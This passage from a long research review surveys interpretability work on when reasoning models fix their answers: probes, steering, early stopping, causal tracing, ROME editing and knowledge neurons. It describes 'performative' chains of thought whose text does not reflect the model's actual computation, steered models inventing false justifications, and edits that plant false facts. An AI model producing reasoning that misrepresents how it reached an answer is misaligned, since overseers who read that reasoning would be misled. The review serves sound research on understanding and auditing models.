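The contrast is much sharper for R1 than for GPT-OSS, which still scored about half as high on the hard questions as on the easy ones. Boppana and colleagues think the contrast arises because MMLU mostly requires recall and GPQA requires several steps of reasoning. This is plausible, but the GPQA questions are also harder, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

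Some of the gap is unavoidable. The monitor has no text to read at the start, so it must lag when a model can answer at once. The experimenters also told it to prefer "none" to an early guess. The measure uses relative position in the text, so it cannot distinguish a model that wrote three unnecessary paragraphs from one that wrote thirty.

One R1 response to a question about the meaning of "New World Order" shows what performative reasoning can look like. The probe put more than 90% probability on option B as soon as the prompt ended, and its confidence never changed, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, however, the probe at first put high probability on the answer that would be right for Python 2. R1 later wrote that the versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

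Changes of direction in the text, such as "wait" or "I see now", seem to reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 R1 responses, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and stayed there. These responses had 0.020 changes of direction per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. But in some settings the text changed direction after the probe's reading changed, and in others before.

### Where the early answer sits

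Averaged over all positions in the text, a linear probe on a single token predicted R1's answer just 31.85% of the time, compared with 87.98% for the attention probe. In a control task with random labels, an attention probe reached 28.24%, about chance.

The failure of the single-token probe suggests that R1 does not encode "the answer is B" in the same form at every token. The information may be present at a few tokens, where later tokens can access it through attention. A probe that pools the whole text could in principle combine clues that the model never combines. This is less of a concern with forced answering, because the model combines the clues itself.

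If a model has its answer early, it should be able to stop early. Boppana and colleagues cut off R1's reasoning once the probe was confident enough and took the probe's choice as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. Their headline figures, for "similar accuracy", are savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, so the savings depend on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. R1 apparently wrote a good deal after it had what it needed to answer, even on hard questions.

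### Answers present before the first word

Cox and colleagues looked for the answer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, without R1's reinforcement training. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as a man talking into an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a claim about sport was plausible, whether some behaviour was acceptable, and whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

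Their probe used the difference between the average hidden state before a "yes" and the average before a "no":

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

How closely a new state aligned with $w$ predicted the eventual answer with an AUC of at least 0.988 for anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, 0.808 to 0.961 for sport, and only 0.688 to 0.878 for logic. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on logic, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. It barely changed that model's accuracy on anachronisms. Boppana and colleagues found the same contrast between easy and hard questions in much larger models.

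A single-token linear probe worked here although it failed on R1. Two differences probably explain this. Cox and colleagues always read the same token, whereas the probe on R1 had to work anywhere in a long text. Their probe also predicted "yes" or "no", which have the same meaning in every question of a task, while the letter B means something different in each question.

To test whether the direction also influences the answer, they added it to the hidden states as the model wrote, a technique known as steering:

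$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Steering often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in random directions perpendicular to $w$. In one example, a push towards "yes" led a model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new, incorrect answer. In another, a model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

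Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar experiment on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied when the models decide to call a tool, which is an external program such as a search engine or a calendar. A linear probe on the state before the first reasoning token predicted this decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUC fell early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's predictions at the beginning and end agreed in over 80% of cases.

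Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark. At the strongest setting with reasoning switched on, the rate ranged from 11%, when the experimenters steered GLM-Z1-9B away from calling tools on one benchmark, to 79%, when they steered it towards calling tools on the other. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions. The written reasoning often adapted to the steering. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, its reasoning led to setting the volume to 100.

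These results are weaker evidence for an early commitment than they first appear. Some of the tool-use prompts may come with no tools, which would make a call unlikely whatever the model is computing, so a probe could do well partly by reading features of the prompt. Both groups also kept adding the direction while the model wrote, including during the answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the final words directly, rather than changing an early decision that then shaped the text. Testing this would require stopping the steering before the answer begins.

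A model can also change its early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with "...", at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, between 52% and 78% of answers changed on the anachronism task, where their probes were almost perfect. Since the models often followed misleading reasoning even though they did not need the text to answer, Cox and colleagues' term "pre-committed" is rather strong.

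It is less clear how far this extends to reasoning models. In GPT-OSS 20B, Cox and colleagues found that the probe worked well only for anachronisms and that steering had a negligible effect on every task. They suggest that reasoning models may depend more on what they write. But steering may have failed because of the method used. Esakkiraja and colleagues excluded the same model from their steering experiments because they thought its architecture, which sends each token through only some of the model's parts, required a different technique.

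*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before a chain of thought is complete, a model's hidden states carry information about whether the reasoning will succeed. The hidden states need not also contain the answer, since they could reflect that a question is easy before the model has solved it.

### The final answer or the next option to be named

A chain of thought on a multiple-choice question usually mentions several options. Just before the model writes "B", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce "B", even if the model is about to reject that option. A probe could detect this information and appear to have found a decision.

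Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two signals by training one probe to predict the option the model was about to name and another, of the same design, to predict its final answer. They read both at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and only where it had not yet named the right one. With $K$ candidates, their measure was:

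$$\Delta = \left[\text{Acc}(\text{next}) - \frac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(\text{final}) - \frac{1}{K}\right]$$

Each bracketed figure is the probe's accuracy minus chance. Chance is higher for the next mention because the candidate mentioned next is always wrong, which leaves one fewer to choose from.

On an artificial puzzle in which the model follows chains of rules to one of several candidates, probes on Qwen3.5-4B identified the candidate the model would mention next 96.6% of the time (chance 23.4%) and the final answer 22.1% of the time (chance 18.6%). After subtracting chance, the gap between the two was 0.696, compared with 0.575 for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's accuracy on the final answer rose from 18.2% at sixteen tokens before the model wrote it to 39.3% at four tokens and 85.7% at one. A researcher who tested only that last position might conclude that the model had already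 settled on its answer, when the probe had only detected the word the model was about to write.

The hidden states might have encoded the final answer too weakly for the probe to detect. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to these states. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7% with a signal at a tenth of full strength, so the probe could detect this kind of signal. It could still have missed an answer that the model encodes differently.

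This puzzle is a poor test of early answers, however, because the models seem unable to solve it without writing out their reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.8% when it answered directly, which is no better than guessing, and 51.1% when it reasoned first, so there was probably no early answer to find. The result shows how a probe can mislead, but it does not contradict the finding that R1 has its answer early on recall questions.

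Han and colleagues therefore also tried to reproduce that finding with a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger model, R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning on MMLU-Redux, their probe identified the letter of the model's final answer 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. The probe reached 91.5% only at the end of the reasoning. Just before the model first named an option other than its final answer, the probes identified that option 79.4% of the time and the final answer 30.3% of the time.

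This comparison has problems. The model finished its reasoning within the token limit on only 670 of 1,000 questions. A control also failed. A probe trained on shuffled labels for the next option should have scored about 33%, but it scored 42.6% because models tend to discuss the options in order. Han and colleagues do not count this part of their work as evidence for their main claim. Their probe also took in only 64 tokens at a time, while Boppana and colleagues' probe could use everything from the start of the text.

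### Does model size explain the difference?

Boppana and colleagues tested the distilled versions of R1 too, and found that the answer became readable earlier in larger models. On MMLU-Redux, the average accuracy of the best probe over the whole text rose steadily with size:

| Model | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.8% |
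| 32 billion | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 88.0% |

In the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the text. This is probably because larger models store more of the relevant facts and can answer more questions immediately.

Model size cannot easily explain the near-chance result at 7 billion parameters, because this table includes the same distilled model on the same benchmark. If its probe had stayed near chance for the first half of the text, it would have needed almost perfect accuracy throughout the second half to average 64.5%. But Boppana and colleagues describe a curve that stayed flat for some time and rose late, so the probe's accuracy must have been well above chance early on.

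The follow-up by Han and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave their probe access to the full text and tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, at points where the model was about to name an option other than its final answer. This time the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned, with probe accuracy 62.8 percentage points above a simple baseline, compared with 23.0 points for the next mention. Even before the text had mentioned any option letter, the probe was 40.2 points above the baseline for the final answer. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the truth. In an exploratory run on Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer was also easier to read at one of the two layers tested. The other layer gave no reliable result because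 one of its probes had failed to train properly.

The final answer has an advantage in this comparison because it stays the same throughout a response, while the next letter mentioned keeps changing. But that does not explain how the probe could read the final answer before any letter appeared.

The 64-token window is therefore a better explanation of the failed replication than model size, though nobody has isolated its effect. When Han and colleagues tried the full-text probe on the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, one of their validity checks failed and they reported no result. They also tried to test the artificial puzzle and the MMLU questions under identical conditions, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the puzzle. Nobody knows why the next mention is easier to read on one task and the final answer is easier to read on the other.

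Han and colleagues also swapped hidden states within a single response. Just before the model named one candidate, they inserted the state from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the inserted state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. The test was exploratory, but it suggests that a state can control the next word while having little effect on the final answer.

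### A decision that forms late

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that model size determines whether an answer can be read early. It used Qwen3-8B, the same model in which Han and colleagues could read answers early, but on a different task. The model read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Before the model began to reason, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier given only the text reached 0.631, so the hidden states added almost nothing. The probe stayed close to that baseline through most of the reasoning and rose to 0.976 only at the end.

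Fine-tuning the model to decide without reasoning had the opposite effect, and a probe at the end of the prompt then predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.997. So the same model can decide before or while it writes, depending on its training and how people use it.

The figure of 0.976 comes from the end of the reasoning, when the model has usually written out its case for speaking or staying silent. The hidden states at that point contain information about that text, and Mendi and Bent warn that a probe may recover the explanation rather than the computation behind the decision. The low figure at the beginning is more informative, because the model has not yet written an explanation that the probe could recover.

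They also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, because any disruption pushed the model towards speaking at almost every opportunity, as it did without reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones. The content had a reliable but modest effect, much smaller than the cuts alone had suggested.

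### Writing that builds an inner state

If a model needs to write out its reasoning, the text must give it something it did not have before. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tracked what changes inside QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, over thousands of tokens. The model was given planning puzzles about rearranging blocks, in which the actions had misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up". The rules stayed the same, so the model had to work out from the prompt what "attack" meant. QwQ-32B solved 96% of the puzzles with the usual names but only about a third of the renamed ones. Ordinary instruction-tuned models of a similar size solved almost none of the renamed ones.

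The experimenters made 15 sets of names for the same actions. Every 200 tokens, they collected the hidden states at the words for each action and averaged them. They then subtracted the average over all the actions to isolate what was distinctive about each one. Early in the reasoning, the states for "attack" had little in common with those for the same action under another name. These states became more alike until about 7,000 tokens in, while the states for different actions moved apart. By then, the model represented each action largely by its role in the puzzle.

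Steering suggests that the model uses these refined states. Inserting them early in the model's reasoning on new puzzles raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%. States averaged over many sets of names helped most, which suggests that they aren't tied to particular words. This is a form of portability, though between invented names in English rather than between languages.

Reinforcement training does not seem to create this ability. When QwQ-32B's base model processed text that QwQ had written, its hidden states adapted to the context in a similar way, only slightly more slowly. The reasoning model contributes by producing a text long enough for this adaptation to happen.

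The model built these refined states from rules in the prompt, so they are not parametric knowledge. But with one set of names, made of random strings, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as the familiar one, matched the strings to the ordinary actions and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that it had met some version of the disguised puzzle in training, which would have given it a stored structure to use in place of most of the writing.

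### Why an early answer does not locate the knowledge

Forced answering and early stopping show that a model can often give the same answer without the rest of its text. When this works at the start of the reasoning, the model could use whatever it knew about the question without writing any steps. A probe alone cannot establish this, because it meets only the reading test. Text that a model does not need can still affect it, as the misleading reasoning did in the experiments of Cox and colleagues.

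Reading a state does not reveal which weights produced it, so it does not show where the knowledge is stored. Several facts may have contributed to the answer, or the model could have chosen B because it recognised that the other three options were wrong. In R1, Boppana and colleagues could read the answer from about layer 20 onwards, but that is only where the result of the computation becomes visible.

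Their probe reads a choice between four letters rather than a fact, and they use the same probe for history, law and chemistry. They even applied the probe trained on MMLU-Redux to GPQA-Diamond without retraining it. If someone found and removed the state that stands for "B", R1 might no longer choose B when asked about the New World Order, but whatever its weights hold about the term would still be there.

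An early answer may still involve words inside the model. Cox and colleagues applied the model's final word-scoring step to their probe directions to see which words each direction favoured. They report that the top words for anachronisms tended to be general concepts such as "impossible". This hints that the model may hold its early answer as something like an unspoken word, but the evidence is mixed because the lists for Gemma 2 2B also contained fragments of computer code.

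## Locating stored facts by intervening on the model

Probes don't show where a model stores a fact, so researchers also change something inside the model and see whether its answer changes. Most of these experiments use short prompts that the model completes with a word or two, so it has to recall the fact without writing any reasoning first.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts with a version of activation patching that needs only one sentence. Take "The Space Needle is in the city of", as read by GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

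1. The model reads the sentence normally, and the experimenter saves all its hidden states. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer identify the landmark, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. The model reads the noisy sentence again, but the experimenter puts back the saved state at one token and one layer, then lets the later layers run as usual.

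The two probabilities come from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). The experimenter repeats the third step for every token and layer and measures how far the answer returns each time:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.401, its effect would be 0.4. In practice, experimenters often restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, so the method is less precise than this description suggests.

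Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject (the "le" in "Needle") at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the end of the sentence in the last layers also had large effects, which is expected because the model is about to produce the answer there. At the subject, most of the effect came from the feed-forward blocks. Restoring only their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

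A restored state might only identify the landmark, with later layers retrieving the city, rather than contain the fact itself. Another experiment by Meng and colleagues helps distinguish these possibilities. They restored a state but froze the feed-forward outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher ones helped almost as much as before. The middle feed-forward blocks therefore seem to add something beyond the subject's identity that the answer depends on.

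### Rewriting one fact in the weights

Tracing only measures hidden states. To test whether the weights of the middle feed-forward blocks store facts, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite one. A feed-forward block contains two matrices, and their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the second, $W$. It treats $W$ as a memory that receives a key vector and returns a value vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME makes the landmark's key, $k_*$, return a new value, $v_*$:

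$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

- $k_*$ is the vector that $W$ receives when the model reads the last token of "Space Needle". ROME averages it over 50 short random texts placed before the name, so that the key doesn't depend on one context.
- $v_*$ is an output that would make the model complete the sentence with "Paris". ROME finds it by optimisation, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
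- $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the output that the editor wants and the one that $W$ gives now.
- $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse turns the edit away from directions that many other keys use, which limits the damage to other facts.

The change to $W$ is a single column vector multiplied by a single row vector, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. Its effect on any other key $k$ follows from the formula:

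$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

For the Space Needle's own key, the fraction is 1 and the output is exactly $v_*$. The fraction is close to 0 for an unrelated key, so almost nothing changes. The edit therefore affects only inputs whose keys resemble the key for "Space Needle".

Meng and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. These are their results for GPT-2 XL:

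| Method | New answer more likely than the old one | Same, with the prompt reworded | Similar subjects keep their true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Of the methods Meng and colleagues tried, only ROME did well on all three measures, although the first two require only that the model find the new answer more probable than the old one, not that it actually give the new answer. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they knew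 both where and how the model stored facts.

These results are no longer state of the art. ROME's successor, MEMIT, spreads its update over several layers and can change many facts at once. But *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) points out that MEMIT and two later editors, AlphaEdit and PMET, still rely on assumptions about how weights store facts, as ROME does.

### Knowledge neurons

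Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had already looked for facts at a finer scale. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, and examined the individual neurons between the two matrices of each feed-forward block. For a neuron whose normal activation is $\bar{w}$, they computed

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

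where $P$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has a given activation. Because nothing else changes, the integral comes to $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability that the model would lose if the neuron were silent. For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across most of about nine differently worded prompts, which left an average of 4.13 per fact.

Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. The drop is partly expected, because the method picks neurons that lower the probability when silenced. The neurons' responses to text from the web are more independent evidence. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital responded strongly to sentences that called it the capital and weakly to one that called it an iconic destination. Pairs of facts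 with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while other pairs shared almost none, so some of the neurons may serve a relation rather than a single fact.

Dai and colleagues also replaced facts by altering the weights attached to these neurons. The new answer became the model's top answer in 34.4% of cases, but never did when they altered random neurons instead. The method did poorly in later tests. Meng and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL it made the new answer more likely than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit.

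Dai and colleagues found knowledge neurons mostly in the top layers of BERT, whereas tracing by Meng and colleagues pointed to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. These findings don't directly conflict, because Dai and colleagues examined the position where the model fills in the answer, and the early site that Meng and colleagues found was at the subject.

### Enrichment, then extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked parts of the computation in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to investigate how information gets from the subject of a prompt to the answer. One such prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". They found, as Hochman and colleagues summarise, that early feed-forward blocks load facts about Beats Music onto the last token of its name, and attention in higher layers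 picks out the owner. Between these two stages, attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt.

Geva and colleagues measured the enrichment by applying the model's final word-scoring step to the state at the subject, a readout known as the logit lens. They calculated the share of the 50 top words that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share approached 50% in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Cancelling the early feed-forward blocks cut the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for cancelling attention.

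They found the order of the later stages by preventing the last position from attending to other tokens. Blocking attention to the relation's tokens in earlier layers lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%, and blocking attention to the subject's tokens in later layers lowered it by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer. Its average rank in the subject's state at that point was only about 1,000, so attention was selecting the answer rather than passing on a word that already ranked first.

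Some of the knowledge may also be in the attention weights. In 30.2% of these extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights linked the subject to the answer. So even in these two models, a fact may not be stored in a single place.

The relative importance of attention and feed-forward blocks also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on several model families. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward blocks had the largest effect, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention had a larger effect, but freezing the same attention layers at their noisy values made little difference. Choe and colleagues suspected that freezing had not suppressed attention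 enough. When they instead set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero, the results again suggested that early attention mattered more. The conflicting results could also be explained by redundant routes to a fact, like those that Hochman and colleagues found.

### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, the place it finds should also be the best place to edit that fact. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing only on average across facts. Hase and colleagues compared them for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They measured the tracing effect at nine layers and edited the fact with ROME at each of those layers.

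ROME and MEMIT normally edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but the tracing effect for many facts peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. This mismatch had no apparent effect on how well the edits worked. Edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible rise in the probability of the new answer, and edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved more than 96%. Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

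Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the success of each edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. This comparison understates how well tracing predicts success, because nearly every edit outside the last layer succeeded, which left little variation to explain. But tracing also added little for other measures of success and for editing methods whose success varied more.

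They then made the editing task progressively more like tracing. For a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, they tried to:

- make the model answer "Sweden";
- make it give the answer that it had given to the noisy prompt;
- make "Spain" less likely;
- make "Spain" more likely;
- make it answer "Spain" despite noise on the university's name.

Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. Its failure to help make "Spain" less likely is especially awkward, because knowing where a fact is stored should help someone erase it.

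Hase and colleagues' explanation is that a model builds up information gradually over its layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, the layers where tracing finds the information can differ from the layers where an edit can change the outcome, without either result being wrong. They also defend part of the original finding. Tracing identified the last token of the subject as important, and edits there do work better on average than edits at other tokens.

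Their objection is weaker against tracing itself than against using edits to confirm its results. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthened the objection by testing random locations. They studied truthful answering in Alpaca-7B rather than stored facts. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and shown that adding a vector to them made answers more truthful. The same procedure at 16 random heads did much less, which seemed to confirm the location.

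Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads worked about as well as editing all the heads, but editing random heads often worked equally well. Of 24 heads they picked at random, five were enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well with the probe. An edit can apparently succeed because it is powerful, not because of where it is made. It is therefore evidence of location only if it does better than an equally well-made edit elsewhere. The results for ROME in GPT-J suggest that many edits of facts would also fail this test, at least when the alternative is another layer.

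*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that tracing can locate the same fact in different layers depending on the wording of the prompt, though a fact's location should not depend on how one asks about it. Tracing pointed to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. For the Space Needle, the location shifted between layers 18 and 14. Tracing may still identify a broad region of the model, but these results make it hard to trust for a single layer.

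Some researchers have responded by changing what they try to locate. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in three models and found that a rule's formula and its description in words had their largest effects in earlier layers, while specific instances of the rule had theirs in the middle layers. Other researchers look for smaller components. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that editors guided by causal tracing often disturb similar but unrelated facts, and it reports better results from selecting individual neurons, though with somewhat less fluent output. *SCAN* (2026) traced facts to smaller components in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. About half of these components were at the last token, and they clustered in shallow layers and again in middle-to-deep ones.

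These may well be better ways to edit a model, but as evidence of where facts are stored, better edits face the same objection as before unless they also beat the best edits at other locations. Many researchers who edit models have stopped tracing individual facts. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes tracing as a way to identify the layer to edit or merely to motivate a fixed choice of layer, and *CounterMoral* (2026) used the default layer in a software library.

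### Facts or patterns of wording

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, accept that the neurons matter but deny that they hold knowledge. They applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar, using sentences in which BERT had to choose between words such as "this" and "these". The method worked as well for grammar as for facts. It identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", in the same upper layers where it finds neurons for facts.

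Silencing the plural neuron made "several" and "multiple" less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" can be used with singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plural ones. This suggests that the neuron tracks which words appear together rather than grammatical number. Silencing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between singular and plural. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward weights hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

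The grammar result does not by itself show that the neurons for Dublin lack factual content. Dai and colleagues expected some neurons to respond to grammar or vocabulary and tried to remove them by keeping only neurons that differently worded prompts had in common. The prompts in the grammar experiment shared grammatical number, so the filter could not remove neurons that respond to it. The original study may have the same problem, because every prompt for a fact has the same answer. A neuron that only promoted the word "Dublin" would also pass the filter. The weak response to "iconic destination" counts against this explanation, but not decisively, since BERT may have been less confident that "Dublin" belonged in that sentence.

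Niu and colleagues make a stronger argument using ROME edits. After an edit made GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", the model still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In their larger tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, at least 96% of edits succeeded on the original statement, but far fewer carried over to reversed statements or synonyms.

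Both failures are unsurprising given how ROME edits the model. ROME attaches the new answer to the key for "toothache", and "tooth pain" probably has a different key. In a sentence that starts with "Ottawa", the key for "Canada" does not appear before the model has to name the country. Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in only one direction and that changing both directions requires two edits.

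ROME's edits may work in only one direction because models store facts that way in the first place. Nearly all the unedited models that Calderon and colleagues tested also did worse on reverse questions. This would support ROME as an account of the mechanism, but it would also support most of what Niu and colleagues wanted to show, because a link that works only from one name to another is close to a pattern of wording. The failure with "tooth pain" is harder to explain this way, unless the unedited model also treats the two expressions as unrelated.

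### What else changes with an edited fact

If an edit changes the software engineer Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about which city he studied in should also change from Dublin to Boston. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which editing methods succeeded about 90% of the time on reworded prompts but only about 50% on questions about such consequences. These failures could mean that an edit changes little more than one association. They could also occur because the model has memorised a separate link between Humphrey and Dublin, which an edit to his university would not change.

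An edit can also change things that it should not. RippleEdits, a benchmark from Cohen and colleagues, tests both kinds of error. As *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) explains, it asks about:

- facts that follow logically from the edited one;
- two-step questions that pass through it;
- the same subject under another name;
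- other facts about the subject, which should stay as they were;
- other correct answers to the same question, which the model should keep.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 edits from this benchmark on several models, including Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. The edits always preserved other correct answers to the edited question, but they did not always preserve other facts about the subject. After successful edits, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 scored only 41–65% on those facts. Diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right, scored 51–73%. According to the study, these figures should not be compared closely because each score covers only the successful edits, which numbered from 18 to 99 depending on the condition.

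Editing one fact can also damage facts about other subjects. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes side effects on the same subject from those that arise because two facts have overlapping hidden representations. Tests limited to the edited subject often miss the second kind. This damage is a problem for editing, but it is also evidence that the weights do not store each fact separately, since changing one fact can disturb another with no obvious connection to it.

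### Localisation and the four tests

The evidence from localisation is strongest on the *use* test. Restoring a state brings back "Seattle", and blocking attention to the subject makes the right answer less likely, so the model uses what those states contain. It is less clear how specific the contents are, because a clean state at "Needle" restores whatever the noise destroyed about the landmark, not only its city. The words that Geva and colleagues found at the subject give some support on the *reading* test, but they describe the subject in general and need not include the particular fact needed to answer a prompt.

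The best evidence on removal comes from Dai and colleagues, who erased a whole relation from BERT. They zeroed the weights attached to 20 neurons that often appeared for facts about places of birth. BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the right words, rose by 107% on prompts about birthplaces and by only 1% on prompts about other relations. For places of work, it rose by 141%, and by 10% on prompts about other relations. This separates one kind of fact from others, but the experiment did not measure verbal reasoning, so it can't show whether facts are separable from it.

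Localisation does worst on *portability*. Edits usually still work after a simple rewording that keeps the subject's name, but many fail when the prompt uses synonyms, reverses the statement or asks about a consequence of the edited fact. The layer that tracing identifies also changes with the wording. These experiments used English prompts, and Dai and colleagues left open how knowledge neurons work in multilingual models.

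The one-step prompts show that a model can recall a fact without a chain of thought, but not that the recall is independent of words. ROME optimizes its new value to make the word "Paris" more likely, and the logit lens can only translate a state into a list of words. These results would appear whether the model had stored a link between a landmark and its city or only a link between their names.

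## Combining facts without writing the steps

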